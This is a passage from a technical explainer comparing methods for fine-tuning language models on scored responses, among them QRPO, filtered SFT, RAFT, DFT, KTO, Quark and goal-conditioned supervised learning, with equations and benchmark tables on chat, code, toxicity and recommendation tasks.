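$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}(\theta) = \left(q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the quantile. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77. A response with a quantile of 0.91 has a target of 0.14 for its implicit reward, so training aims to make it about four times as likely as under the reference model. A response with a quantile of 0.45 has a target of −0.32, which makes it about 24 times less likely. Lowering both responses by the same amount, which leaves DPO's loss unchanged, would move at least one of them away from its target.

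QRPO can train offline on a dataset with one response per prompt, but the reference model must first write more responses to every prompt (Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20), and a scorer must rate them. A shop's log of star ratings therefore isn't enough, because no customer has rated what the reference model would have recommended. Li and colleagues' goal-conditioned method can use such a log without extra responses or ratings.

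With one extra response, the minimum, the quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the extra one, and 0 otherwise. QRPO therefore still relies on comparing two responses to the same prompt, although it trains on only one of them.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. One of the methods, REBEL, also uses pairs but learns from how much the two scores differ. In the chat experiments, the same reward model supplied the scores and ranked the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and the average share of tests passed for LeetCode.

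| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO comes first or ties for first in every row, although its lead with Mistral is negligible. It needed only one extra response per prompt for the Magpie-Air data and three for UltraFeedback. QRPO and REBEL also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. The reward model was trained with a correction for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that reducing its scores to simple preferences loses this correction.

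Quantiles record how responses rank but not how far apart they are. A response that narrowly beats 91% of the others gets the same 0.91 as one that beats them easily. If the policy improves far beyond the reference model, nearly all its good responses will have quantiles close to 1, and the quantiles will hardly distinguish between them. Updating the reference model between rounds would restore the differences, but it would require generating and scoring new responses.

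QRPO doesn't entirely prevent displacement either. At $\beta = 0.1$, only responses in the top 23% of what the reference model writes become more likely, and at 0.01 only those in the top 5%. In the offline experiments, preferred responses became more likely at $\beta = 0.1$, but at 0.01 and below both preferred and rejected responses became less likely. The best chat results still came from $\beta = 0.0003$. Models trained this way improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply, and Matrenok and colleagues advise against such small values when a model has to perform well on many tasks.

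## What is lost when scores are cut into good and bad?

SFT doesn't need paired data, but its loss doesn't use scores either. A developer who wants to use SFT on scored data must decide which responses are good enough to imitate. The six-column table lists this binary splitting for SFT alone. The split discards the differences in quality among the kept responses and anything the model could have learned from the rejected ones.

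### Choosing a cutoff

Filtered SFT keeps the responses that score above a cutoff and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Suppose ten responses score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Keeping the best four gives an average score of 0.85. Keeping the best two raises the average to 0.95 but leaves half as much data. If the developer keeps four, training gives the response that scored 0.7 the same weight as the one that scored 1.0, and the filter discards the response that scored 0.6 along with the one that scored 0.1.

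Li and colleagues tried cutoffs from the top 60% of responses to the top 10%. In the code task, which had 20,000 examples, the loosest cutoff kept 12,000 and the strictest kept 2,000. SFT's results depended heavily on the cutoff, since a loose one lets in weaker examples and a strict one leaves too few. GCSL-bey-NL, which turns the scores into graded goals, did better than SFT at every cutoff. A developer can't know the best cutoff in advance, so finding it takes several training runs.

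A cutoff can also change which prompts remain in the training data. The toxicity data had one response for each of 85,000 prompts, so keeping the top 25% of responses meant dropping three quarters of the prompts. The dropped prompts were probably the ones most likely to provoke a toxic response, where the model most needed training.

### Rejection sampling

Developers can avoid losing so many prompts by generating several responses to each one and keeping the best. This is rejection sampling, also known as RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. The policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, a scorer rates them, and SFT trains the policy on the highest-scoring ones. In mathematics, these are normally the responses with the correct final answer. The updated policy then generates responses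 to the next batch.

In this form, RAFT is online and needs a scorer throughout training, like GRPO. It becomes offline if the developer generates and filters the responses only once. STaR, an older and similar method, restarts training from the original pretrained model in every round and has the model write one response per problem. For difficult problems, it can put the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write the reasoning.

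RAFT still trains more on easy problems than on hard ones. With four responses per problem, a problem the policy solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 training examples on average, one it solves 10% of the time yields 0.4, and one it never solves yields none.

### What does filtered SFT maximise?

Imitating good responses is closely related to maximising a score. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) adapts a result from earlier work on reinforcement learning to show that filtered SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

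Let the reward $R(x,y)$ be 1 if a response passes the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ is then the probability that the policy writes a passing response. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the data, which is also where training starts. The expected reward can be written as an average over that model's responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\, R(x,y)\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

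For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Replacing $u$ with the smaller quantity gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; p + p\;\mathbb{E}_{y \text{ passes}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $p$ is the share of the original responses that pass. Only $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ changes during training, and its average over the passing responses is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. So every reduction in the SFT loss raises the bound.

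The two sides of $u \ge 1 + \log u$ are equal only when $u = 1$, which holds at the start of training. As the policy moves away from the original model, which generated the data, the bound falls further below the true expected reward. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.2. The table compares two policies that training might produce.

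| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spread over both answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Concentrated on A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.90 | −0.36 |

The concentrated policy is right 90% of the time, but its bound is much lower than the bound for a policy that is right 60% of the time. A policy can earn a high expected reward by giving only one of the good answers, but the SFT loss penalises it heavily for neglecting any answer in the data. A policy that could fit the data perfectly would give A and B a probability of 0.5 each and always be right. The looseness of the bound therefore matters when the model can't match all the good responses exactly, as is usual with a large and varied dataset.

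The bound in the derivation applies to the probability of passing, not the average score, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that always just passes from one that always gets full marks.

Qin and Springenberg restore gradations in the scores by setting several cutoffs and rewarding a response for each one it passes. Their method, SFT(Q), copies a response into the training set once for every cutoff it passes. With cutoffs of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 in the ten-response example, the response scoring 0.7 appears once and the one scoring 1.0 appears four times. The training set keeps all four responses, and its average score is 0.90, compared with 0.85 when they are weighted equally.

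Li and colleagues tested much the same idea as a control for their own method. On the code task, copying the better responses raised SFT's combined score for correctness and speed from 0.563 to 0.598. On the toxicity task, it lowered the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic response from 0.139 to 0.132. The control also used the average score as its cutoff instead of the top 25%, so the grades may not explain the whole improvement. Even if they do, the gain from weighting alone is modest.

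### Importance-weighted SFT

Another way to improve filtered SFT is to tighten the bound. Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), also from Qin and Springenberg, multiplies each good response's term in the loss by

$$\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $q$ is a distribution that the developer can choose. The closer $q$ is to the current policy, the tighter the bound. If $q$ equalled the concentrated policy in the table, answer A would have a weight of 4.5 and answer B a weight of 0.005, so neglecting B would cost almost nothing.

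Weights this extreme make the updates noisy, so iw-SFT limits them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses iw-SFT as a baseline, gives the range as 0.2 to 1.8. Computing the weights also requires keeping the reference model in memory.

Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, both better than standard SFT on the same data. In the later version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that iw-SFT did better than the other rival methods on the code task but worse than GCSL-bey-NL.

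### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) needs no reference model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the probability that the policy currently gives the token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number.

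Wu and colleagues begin by rewriting SFT as a policy-gradient method. The policy gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and each success has a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the demonstration has a probability of 0.01, the policy would reproduce it about once in 100 attempts, and that success would have a weight of 100. *GFT* (2026) derives the same result and describes SFT as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the weight, which DFT's multiplier cancels.

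However, SFT takes the demonstration from a dataset instead of sampling it from the policy, so the hundredfold weight doesn't appear in an actual update. In practice, SFT and DFT differ in how strongly they push up each token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability $p$. The push is $1-p$ in SFT and $p(1-p)$ in DFT. These are almost equal for a token with a probability of 0.99, but for one with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 in SFT and 0.0099 in DFT. DFT therefore has little effect on tokens to which the policy gives a very low probability.

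Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

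DFT was also tested on filtered data. The smaller Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and a checker kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers reached 24.0%, and DFT reached 35.4%. DFT's weighting has to be applied token by token, because the probability of a whole response is so small that multiplying the loss by it left the model almost unchanged.

The gains are largest for the Qwen2.5-Math models, which other researchers have improved even with random rewards. This suggests that DFT works partly by strengthening abilities that a model already has. Results on factual questions support this explanation, since SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model gives the right answer a low probability when it hasn't learned the fact, and DFT barely trains on low-probability answers.

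Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in medical knowledge. They prove that DFT has a tighter bound than SFT whenever the policy gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. But DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that are already likely, which makes them even more likely, and training gradually focuses on fewer examples. To counter this, they add a KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three medical tests with Llama 2 7B, an older model, and on five mathematics tests with Qwen2.5 7B.

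| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 examples | Mathematics, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The penalty doesn't help SFT, but it changes DFT's drop in performance on the small medical dataset into a large gain. Using the penalty requires the reference model again.

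*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient, but recommends almost the opposite of DFT's weighting, which favours what the model already finds likely. It objects that SFT gives the same weight to problems the model has mastered as to problems it can't solve. To favour what the model still gets wrong, it multiplies the loss by 1 minus the model's current chance of success, so a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1. Since both weightings follow from the same view of SFT, the choice between them has to depend on experiments. Results so far suggest that DFT's weighting suits reasoning better than learning new facts.

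None of these weights depends on how well a response scored. DFT and iw-SFT improve on imitating all the kept responses equally, but they don't restore the scores that the cutoff removed.

### What do the bad responses add?

GRPO lowers the probability of responses that score below average, while RAFT discards them. Xiong and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. In each round, both methods generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems. The researchers also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, and Reinforce, a plain policy gradient method that gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent.

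| Method | Trains on wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | No | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | No | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 53.9 | 29.4 |

GRPO is the best method for both models, but RAFT++ is only 1.4 and 1.9 points behind, and it beats PPO. RAFT++ achieves most of GRPO's improvement over the original models without training on wrong answers. The remaining gap may not be entirely due to wrong answers, because RAFT++ also keeps training on problems where all four answers are correct, while GRPO gives those problems no weight.

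RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. Training only on correct answers quickly makes the policy repeat solutions it has already found, so it finds fewer new ones. GRPO's entropy fell much more slowly. But when they raised the upper limit of RAFT++'s clipping range for the Llama model, its entropy became more stable and its later results improved. So wrong answers seem to help at least partly by preserving variety, which developers can also do by other means.

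Training on some wrong answers does harm. In further runs with Llama, the researchers filtered Reinforce's training data. Removing problems where every answer was wrong gave the biggest improvement, while removing problems where every answer was correct helped little. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each one and has no correct answer whose probability it can raise.

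Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it gives no weight to problems whose sampled answers are all wrong. But subtracting the group's mean reward also gives these problems zero weight, and in another of their runs that change alone didn't improve Reinforce. The experiments show that all-wrong groups can damage training, but they don't fully explain GRPO's advantage.

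Bad responses are more dangerous in offline training. An online policy soon stops generating a response as its probability falls, so training stops lowering it. With a fixed dataset, training keeps reusing the same bad response. Its log-probability can fall without limit, and every further fall still improves a plain policy gradient's objective. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this can ruin the model. Removing the bad responses makes training stable, because training then only raises log-probabilities, which can't exceed zero. Removing them also keeps the policy closer to the model that generated the data, which limits how much the policy can improve before it needs new responses.

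### KTO keeps both classes

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is an offline method that learns from bad responses without pairs. Each record contains one response labeled good or bad. A shop could train on a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even if each customer rated only one recommendation.

KTO's loss uses the same implicit reward as DPO, but compares it with a baseline instead of with the reward of a second response. The baseline is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss falls as the implicit reward of a good response rises above the baseline, or as that of a bad response drops below it. The loss levels off in both directions, so a bad response that is already very unlikely has little further effect.

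KTO still needs a cutoff when the feedback is graded, as Li and colleagues point out. If the cutoff in the ten-response example is between 0.6 and 0.7, KTO trains on all ten responses, whereas filtered SFT trains on four. But KTO gives the response that scored 0.6 the same label as the one that scored 0.1. A response that narrowly misses the cutoff might be worth imitating, but KTO teaches the policy to avoid it. A badly placed cutoff can therefore do more harm in KTO than in filtered SFT, which would only leave that response out.

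### When is there nothing to lose?

The table's "No" for SFT under "no binary data splitting" is accurate for filtered SFT on graded data, but it doesn't apply to SFT on expert demonstrations, which have no scores to split. Even with scores, SFT can avoid the split, because SFT(Q) uses the ordinary SFT loss and only needs extra copies of the better responses.

When feedback is already pass/fail, splitting it into good and bad loses no detail. The final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so filtering removes the wrong answers but hides no differences among the right ones. (Some correct solutions are clearer or shorter than others, but the scores never measured that.) In Li and colleagues' code task, however, scores also depend on speed, so a cutoff treats a barely acceptable program and the fastest one as equally good examples. Similarly, SFT in their recommendation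 task treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as equal to a 5.

DPO's "Yes" in this column also needs qualifying. DPO needs no cutoff, but a pair scored 1.0 and 0.1 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8. Ten scored responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, which preserve the order of the responses but not the gaps between their scores. With only one pair per prompt, as in many preference datasets, most of the order is lost too.

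## How do Quark and goal-conditioned training use scores?

Quark and goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) put the score into the model's input, whereas filtered SFT uses scores only to choose its examples. Each training example contains a prompt, a label showing how well the response scored, and the response itself. The model learns to write the response given the prompt and the label. A bad response is a correct example of what a low score looks like, so the developer doesn't have to discard it or train the model to make it less likely. After training, the user puts the label for a high score in front of a new prompt to request a high-scoring response.

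### Rewards as commands

The idea comes from research on agents that play games and control robots. Most reinforcement learning methods predict rewards or use them to weight updates. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The network receives a command such as "get 10 points within 20 steps" and learns which actions carry it out.

The training data come from attempts labelled with the scores they achieved. Suppose an agent tries for 10 points in 20 steps and gets 4. The attempt still shows how to get 4 points in 20 steps, so it becomes a training example for that command. Any shorter stretch of the attempt also shows how to get the points the agent earned during it, so a run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples.

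Schmidhuber also proposed commands of the form "more than this much". The trainer switches on an extra input and states half, three quarters or seven eighths of what the agent earned. A stretch that earned 8 points becomes an example of getting more than 4, more than 6 and more than 7. Li and colleagues' threshold goals follow the same principle, as they acknowledge in the later version of their paper.

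*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) tested these commands on two simple problems. In one, the agent chose between six options that paid 1 to 6 points. When told to get more than a given amount, it mostly chose the option that paid 6. In the other, it had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the same kind of command produced scores only slightly above the amount requested. Ashley and colleagues suspect the results differed because of the mix of training examples. A "more than" command defines success, but how far the policy exceeds the threshold seems to depend on the data.

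*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to GPT-style models by training one on records of past attempts. Before each action, the record includes the total reward the agent earned from that point on. To use the model, a person sets a target reward, and a program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. A language model's response normally gets one score at the end, so a single goal in front of the prompt is enough. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), a later paper on the approach, describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target.

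Chen and colleagues also compared their model with models trained to imitate only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, to see whether it did anything that filtered imitation couldn't. In the table, 100 is an expert's score on the control tasks and a professional player's score on the two Atari games.

| Data | Conditioning on reward | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
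| Simulated control, average | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout, small dataset | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong, small dataset | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Imitating the best tenth of attempts worked as well as conditioning when there was plenty of data. In two games, that filter left too few examples, and conditioning did much better because it learned from every attempt. All the methods scored poorly in two other games. Conditioning should therefore help most when a strict cutoff would leave little data.

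### Quark's training loop

Quark applies the idea online. Lu and colleagues begin with a pool of responses from the original model, each with a score, and then repeat four steps:

1. Sort the whole pool by score and divide it into equal bins, usually five. Each bin has its own special token.
2. Train the policy on responses from every bin, with the bin's token in front of the prompt.
3. Have the policy write a new response to every training prompt, using the token for the top bin.
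4. Score the new responses and add them to the pool.

Writing $g_k$ for the token of bin $k$ and $\mathcal{D}^k$ for the responses in it, the training step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, g_k) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, g_k, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT objective with a token added to the input. The average over $k$ gives each bin an equal share of the training. The second term is a KL penalty with the policy and reference model swapped relative to the standard objective. It penalises the policy for giving a low probability to tokens to which the reference model gives a high probability. Quark calculates this penalty exactly, over the whole vocabulary at each position.

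Each bin holds a fixed share of the pool, so the score needed to reach the top bin rises as the policy improves. Suppose the pool holds 100 responses, and only the 20 in the top bin score above 0.7. The policy generates 100 more, and 50 of them also score above 0.7. The pool now has 70 such responses but only 40 places in the top bin, so the other 30 go into the second bin. In the next round, the top bin's token stands for a higher score.

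### Why Quark needs no value model

Quark uses a sample's score only to choose its bin, which determines the token that goes in front of the prompt. Adding 100 to every score, or multiplying every score by 10, would leave the bins unchanged. PPO needs a baseline as a standard of comparison because the score multiplies the update. In Quark, the rest of the pool serves as that standard.

This is simpler than using a value model but less precise. Quark treats the response as a single action, so it can't credit the score to particular parts of the response. The bins also ignore differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt leads to harmless text 95% of the time and another only 5% of the time. A good value model would predict a low score for the second prompt, so a harmless response to it would get a large advantage. Quark ranks responses to both prompts together, so most of the harmless responses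 in the top bin come from the first prompt. The policy therefore trains on few examples that pair the top token with provocative prompts, where the token matters most, and has to generalise from the easy ones.

### Quark's results with GPT-2

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, on 85,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and used Perspective API to score the outputs. In testing, each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 other prompts. The table gives the toxicity of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and a low value usually means the text is fluent.

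| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

DExperts leaves GPT-2 unchanged and steers it with two other models while it writes. Quark had the lowest toxicity and stayed closest to the original model's fluency. Its lead over PPO was larger on creative writing prompts, which it hadn't trained on, with toxicity scores of 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO. Human judges saw less of a difference. On the kind of prompt Quark had trained on, they rated each method's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons, although they found Quark's more fluent. These results show that conditioning could compete with PPO in 2022, but they cover only a small model and Lu and colleagues' PPO setup.

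The table compares variations on the loop to show which steps matter. The results are from validation prompts, and variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to length.

| New responses come from | Training uses | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with top token | All bins | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Policy with random token | All bins | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
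| Original model | All bins | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Policy with top token | Top bin only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |

When the new responses came from the original model instead of the policy, toxicity was 0.291. This version is close to offline GCSL because the policy never affects its own training data, so the gap between 0.291 and 0.194 suggests how much Quark gained from training online. Training on the top bin alone reduced toxicity the most, but made the text less fluent and much more repetitive. The lower bins seem to keep the policy from overfitting to a narrow set of high-scoring responses.

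The KL penalty made little difference. Removing it lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Quark probably did not need the reference model for this task.

### Offline GCSL

Classic GCSL sorts a fixed dataset into bins once and then trains on it. With $g$ for the bin token, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCSL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, g, y_{<t}).$$

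This is SFT's loss with $g$ added to the input. If feedback already comes in categories, such as star ratings, each category can serve as a bin.

Bayes' rule gives the policy that would fit the data perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, g) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\, P(g \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset and $P(g \mid x, y)$ is the probability that response $y$ meets the goal. If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, this probability is 0 or 1, and the policy for a goal is simply the data with all other responses removed. The table shows this for the three responses to "The sky is".

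| Response | Share of data | Score | Goal: 0.4 to 0.8 | Goal: at least 0.4 | Goal: at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| "up." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| "green." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that, when the data come from the reference model, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective behind DPO, with $\log P(g \mid x, y)$ as the score and $\beta = 1$. Conditioning thus aims at the same kind of solution as PPO and DPO. But the developer can't adjust $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference model, and has to choose a more or less demanding goal instead.

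Scores that depend partly on luck cause a problem. Suppose customers bought two albums equally often. Half of the first album's buyers rated it 5 and half rated it 1, while all of the second album's buyers rated it 4. A policy asked for a rating of exactly 5 will always recommend the first album, although its average rating is only 3. A policy asked for "at least 4" will recommend the second album two thirds of the time, so threshold goals reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports that chance can also disrupt training in which an agent learns repeatedly from its own attempts.

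### Threshold goals and the filter

GCSL-bey uses each response as an example for every threshold it meets. With thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$, a response in bin $q$ is an example for thresholds 1 to $q$. Li and colleagues then remove the goals with thresholds below the average score of the training data. They argue that nobody will request a poor response, so training should concentrate on the step from good to better.

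If 100 responses are split into five bins of 20, the thresholds are at the bottom of the range and at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. If the average score falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles, only the thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles are above it.

| Responses | Records in classic GCSL | Records in GCSL-bey before the filter | Records in GCSL-bey after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
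| Best 20 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Next 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Middle 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Next 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Worst 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 60 |

After the filter, the best 20 responses appear twice, the next 20 appear once, and the other 60 never appear. GCSL-bey therefore also has a cutoff, which depends on where the average falls. For toxicity and code, SFT kept the top 25% of responses, while GCSL-bey would keep the top 40% if the average was near the middle, as in this example. The table's "Yes" under "no binary data splitting" is right in that GCSL-bey still distinguishes levels of quality among the responses it keeps, but like filtered SFT, it learns nothing from the responses below its cutoff.

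SFT(Q), which copies a response once for every cutoff it passes, would also produce the records in the example if its cutoffs were the 60th and 80th percentiles. The only difference is that GCSL-bey attaches a goal to each copy. At test time, the user requests the goal "at least the 80th percentile", whose training examples are the same 20 responses as in classic GCSL's top bin. Li and colleagues expect the policy to do better than those examples by learning how responses improve from one threshold to the next.

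Special tokens have no meaning before training, so the policy has to learn from the data what each one means. GCSL-bey-NL instead states the goal in words and explains the scale. For code, the instruction is to write a correct Python solution with an efficiency score above a number such as 0.92, with a note that scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 is the most efficient. For recommendations, the instruction is to suggest an item that the user would rate 4 or higher. Pretraining has already taught the model roughly what "efficient" means and that 0.92 is more than 0.8.

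### Results with a 4-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues tested four versions of GCSL, which used either bins or thresholds as goals and expressed them as either tokens or words. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each result is an average over three runs.

The toxicity test was similar to Quark's but used 5,000 prompts, with five responses to each. The results aren't comparable with those from GPT-2, partly because the worst of 25 responses is usually more toxic than the worst of five. For code, the training data were 20,000 solutions to problems from Mercury, a benchmark of Python tasks. The pass rate is the share of problems solved correctly. The Beyond Score also measures speed by comparing each program with reference solutions, and is 0 for a program that fails its tests.

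| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic response | Code pass rate | Beyond Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.139 | 3.2% | 0.723 | 0.563 |
| Classic GCSL | 0.134 | 2.7% | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Classic GCSL, goals in words | 0.129 | 2.7% | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| GCSL-bey | 0.125 | 2.5% | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| GCSL-bey-NL | 0.115 | 1.9% | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Thresholds and goals written in words each helped on both tasks, and GCSL-bey-NL, which combines them, did best. On code, DPO had a Beyond Score of 0.498, while AlphaDPO, a variant that adapts DPO's reference model during training, had 0.592. In a separate comparison, PPO and Quark did slightly better than GCSL-bey-NL on both tasks but took longer to train.

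The breakdown by difficulty in the May 2026 version of the paper casts some doubt on the code figures. No program can have a Beyond Score above 1, and failed programs get 0, so the average can't exceed the pass rate. Yet on easy problems GCSL-bey-NL has a pass rate of 0.845 and a Beyond Score of 0.956, and the other three versions of GCSL also have Beyond Scores above their pass rates. AlphaDPO has a higher overall Beyond Score than SFT despite a lower one at every level of difficulty, which is impossible if both were tested on the same problems. Li and colleagues may have calculated some of the figures on different sets of programs.

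GCSL-bey-NL beats SFT at every level of difficulty on both measures, so it is probably better than SFT even if the size of the gap is uncertain. Nearly all of its advantage in pass rate comes from hard problems, where it solved 64.0% and SFT solved 47.5%. The case for classic GCSL is weaker because it has a lower Beyond Score than SFT on medium and hard problems. Its overall lead depends on the easy problems, where the figures are inconsistent.

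The recommendation task had 4,096 training examples and 1,000 test cases. The model wrote the name of an album, and a program ranked the whole catalogue by similarity to that name. The main measure was NDCG, which is higher when the album the customer bought is nearer the top of the list. For the top 10 places, GCSL-bey-NL scored 0.0115, GCSL-bey 0.0107 and classic GCSL 0.0072. SPRec, a method that alternates SFT and DPO, scored 0.0079. GCSL-bey-NL's lead over SPRec is large in relative terms, but all the methods rarely placed the right album in the top 10. A hit in first place counts as 1 and a hit in tenth place as about 0.29, so the lead amounts to roughly 4 to 12 more hits in 1,000 tests.

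A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave similar results for thresholds but not for classic GCSL. On code, the Beyond Score was 0.515 for SFT, 0.501 for classic GCSL, 0.553 for GCSL-bey and 0.610 for GCSL-bey-NL. On toxicity, the scores were close, ranging from 0.114 for SFT to 0.104 for GCSL-bey-NL. Adding a bin token to the prompt therefore doesn't reliably beat filtered SFT.

### Which parts of GCSL-bey matter?

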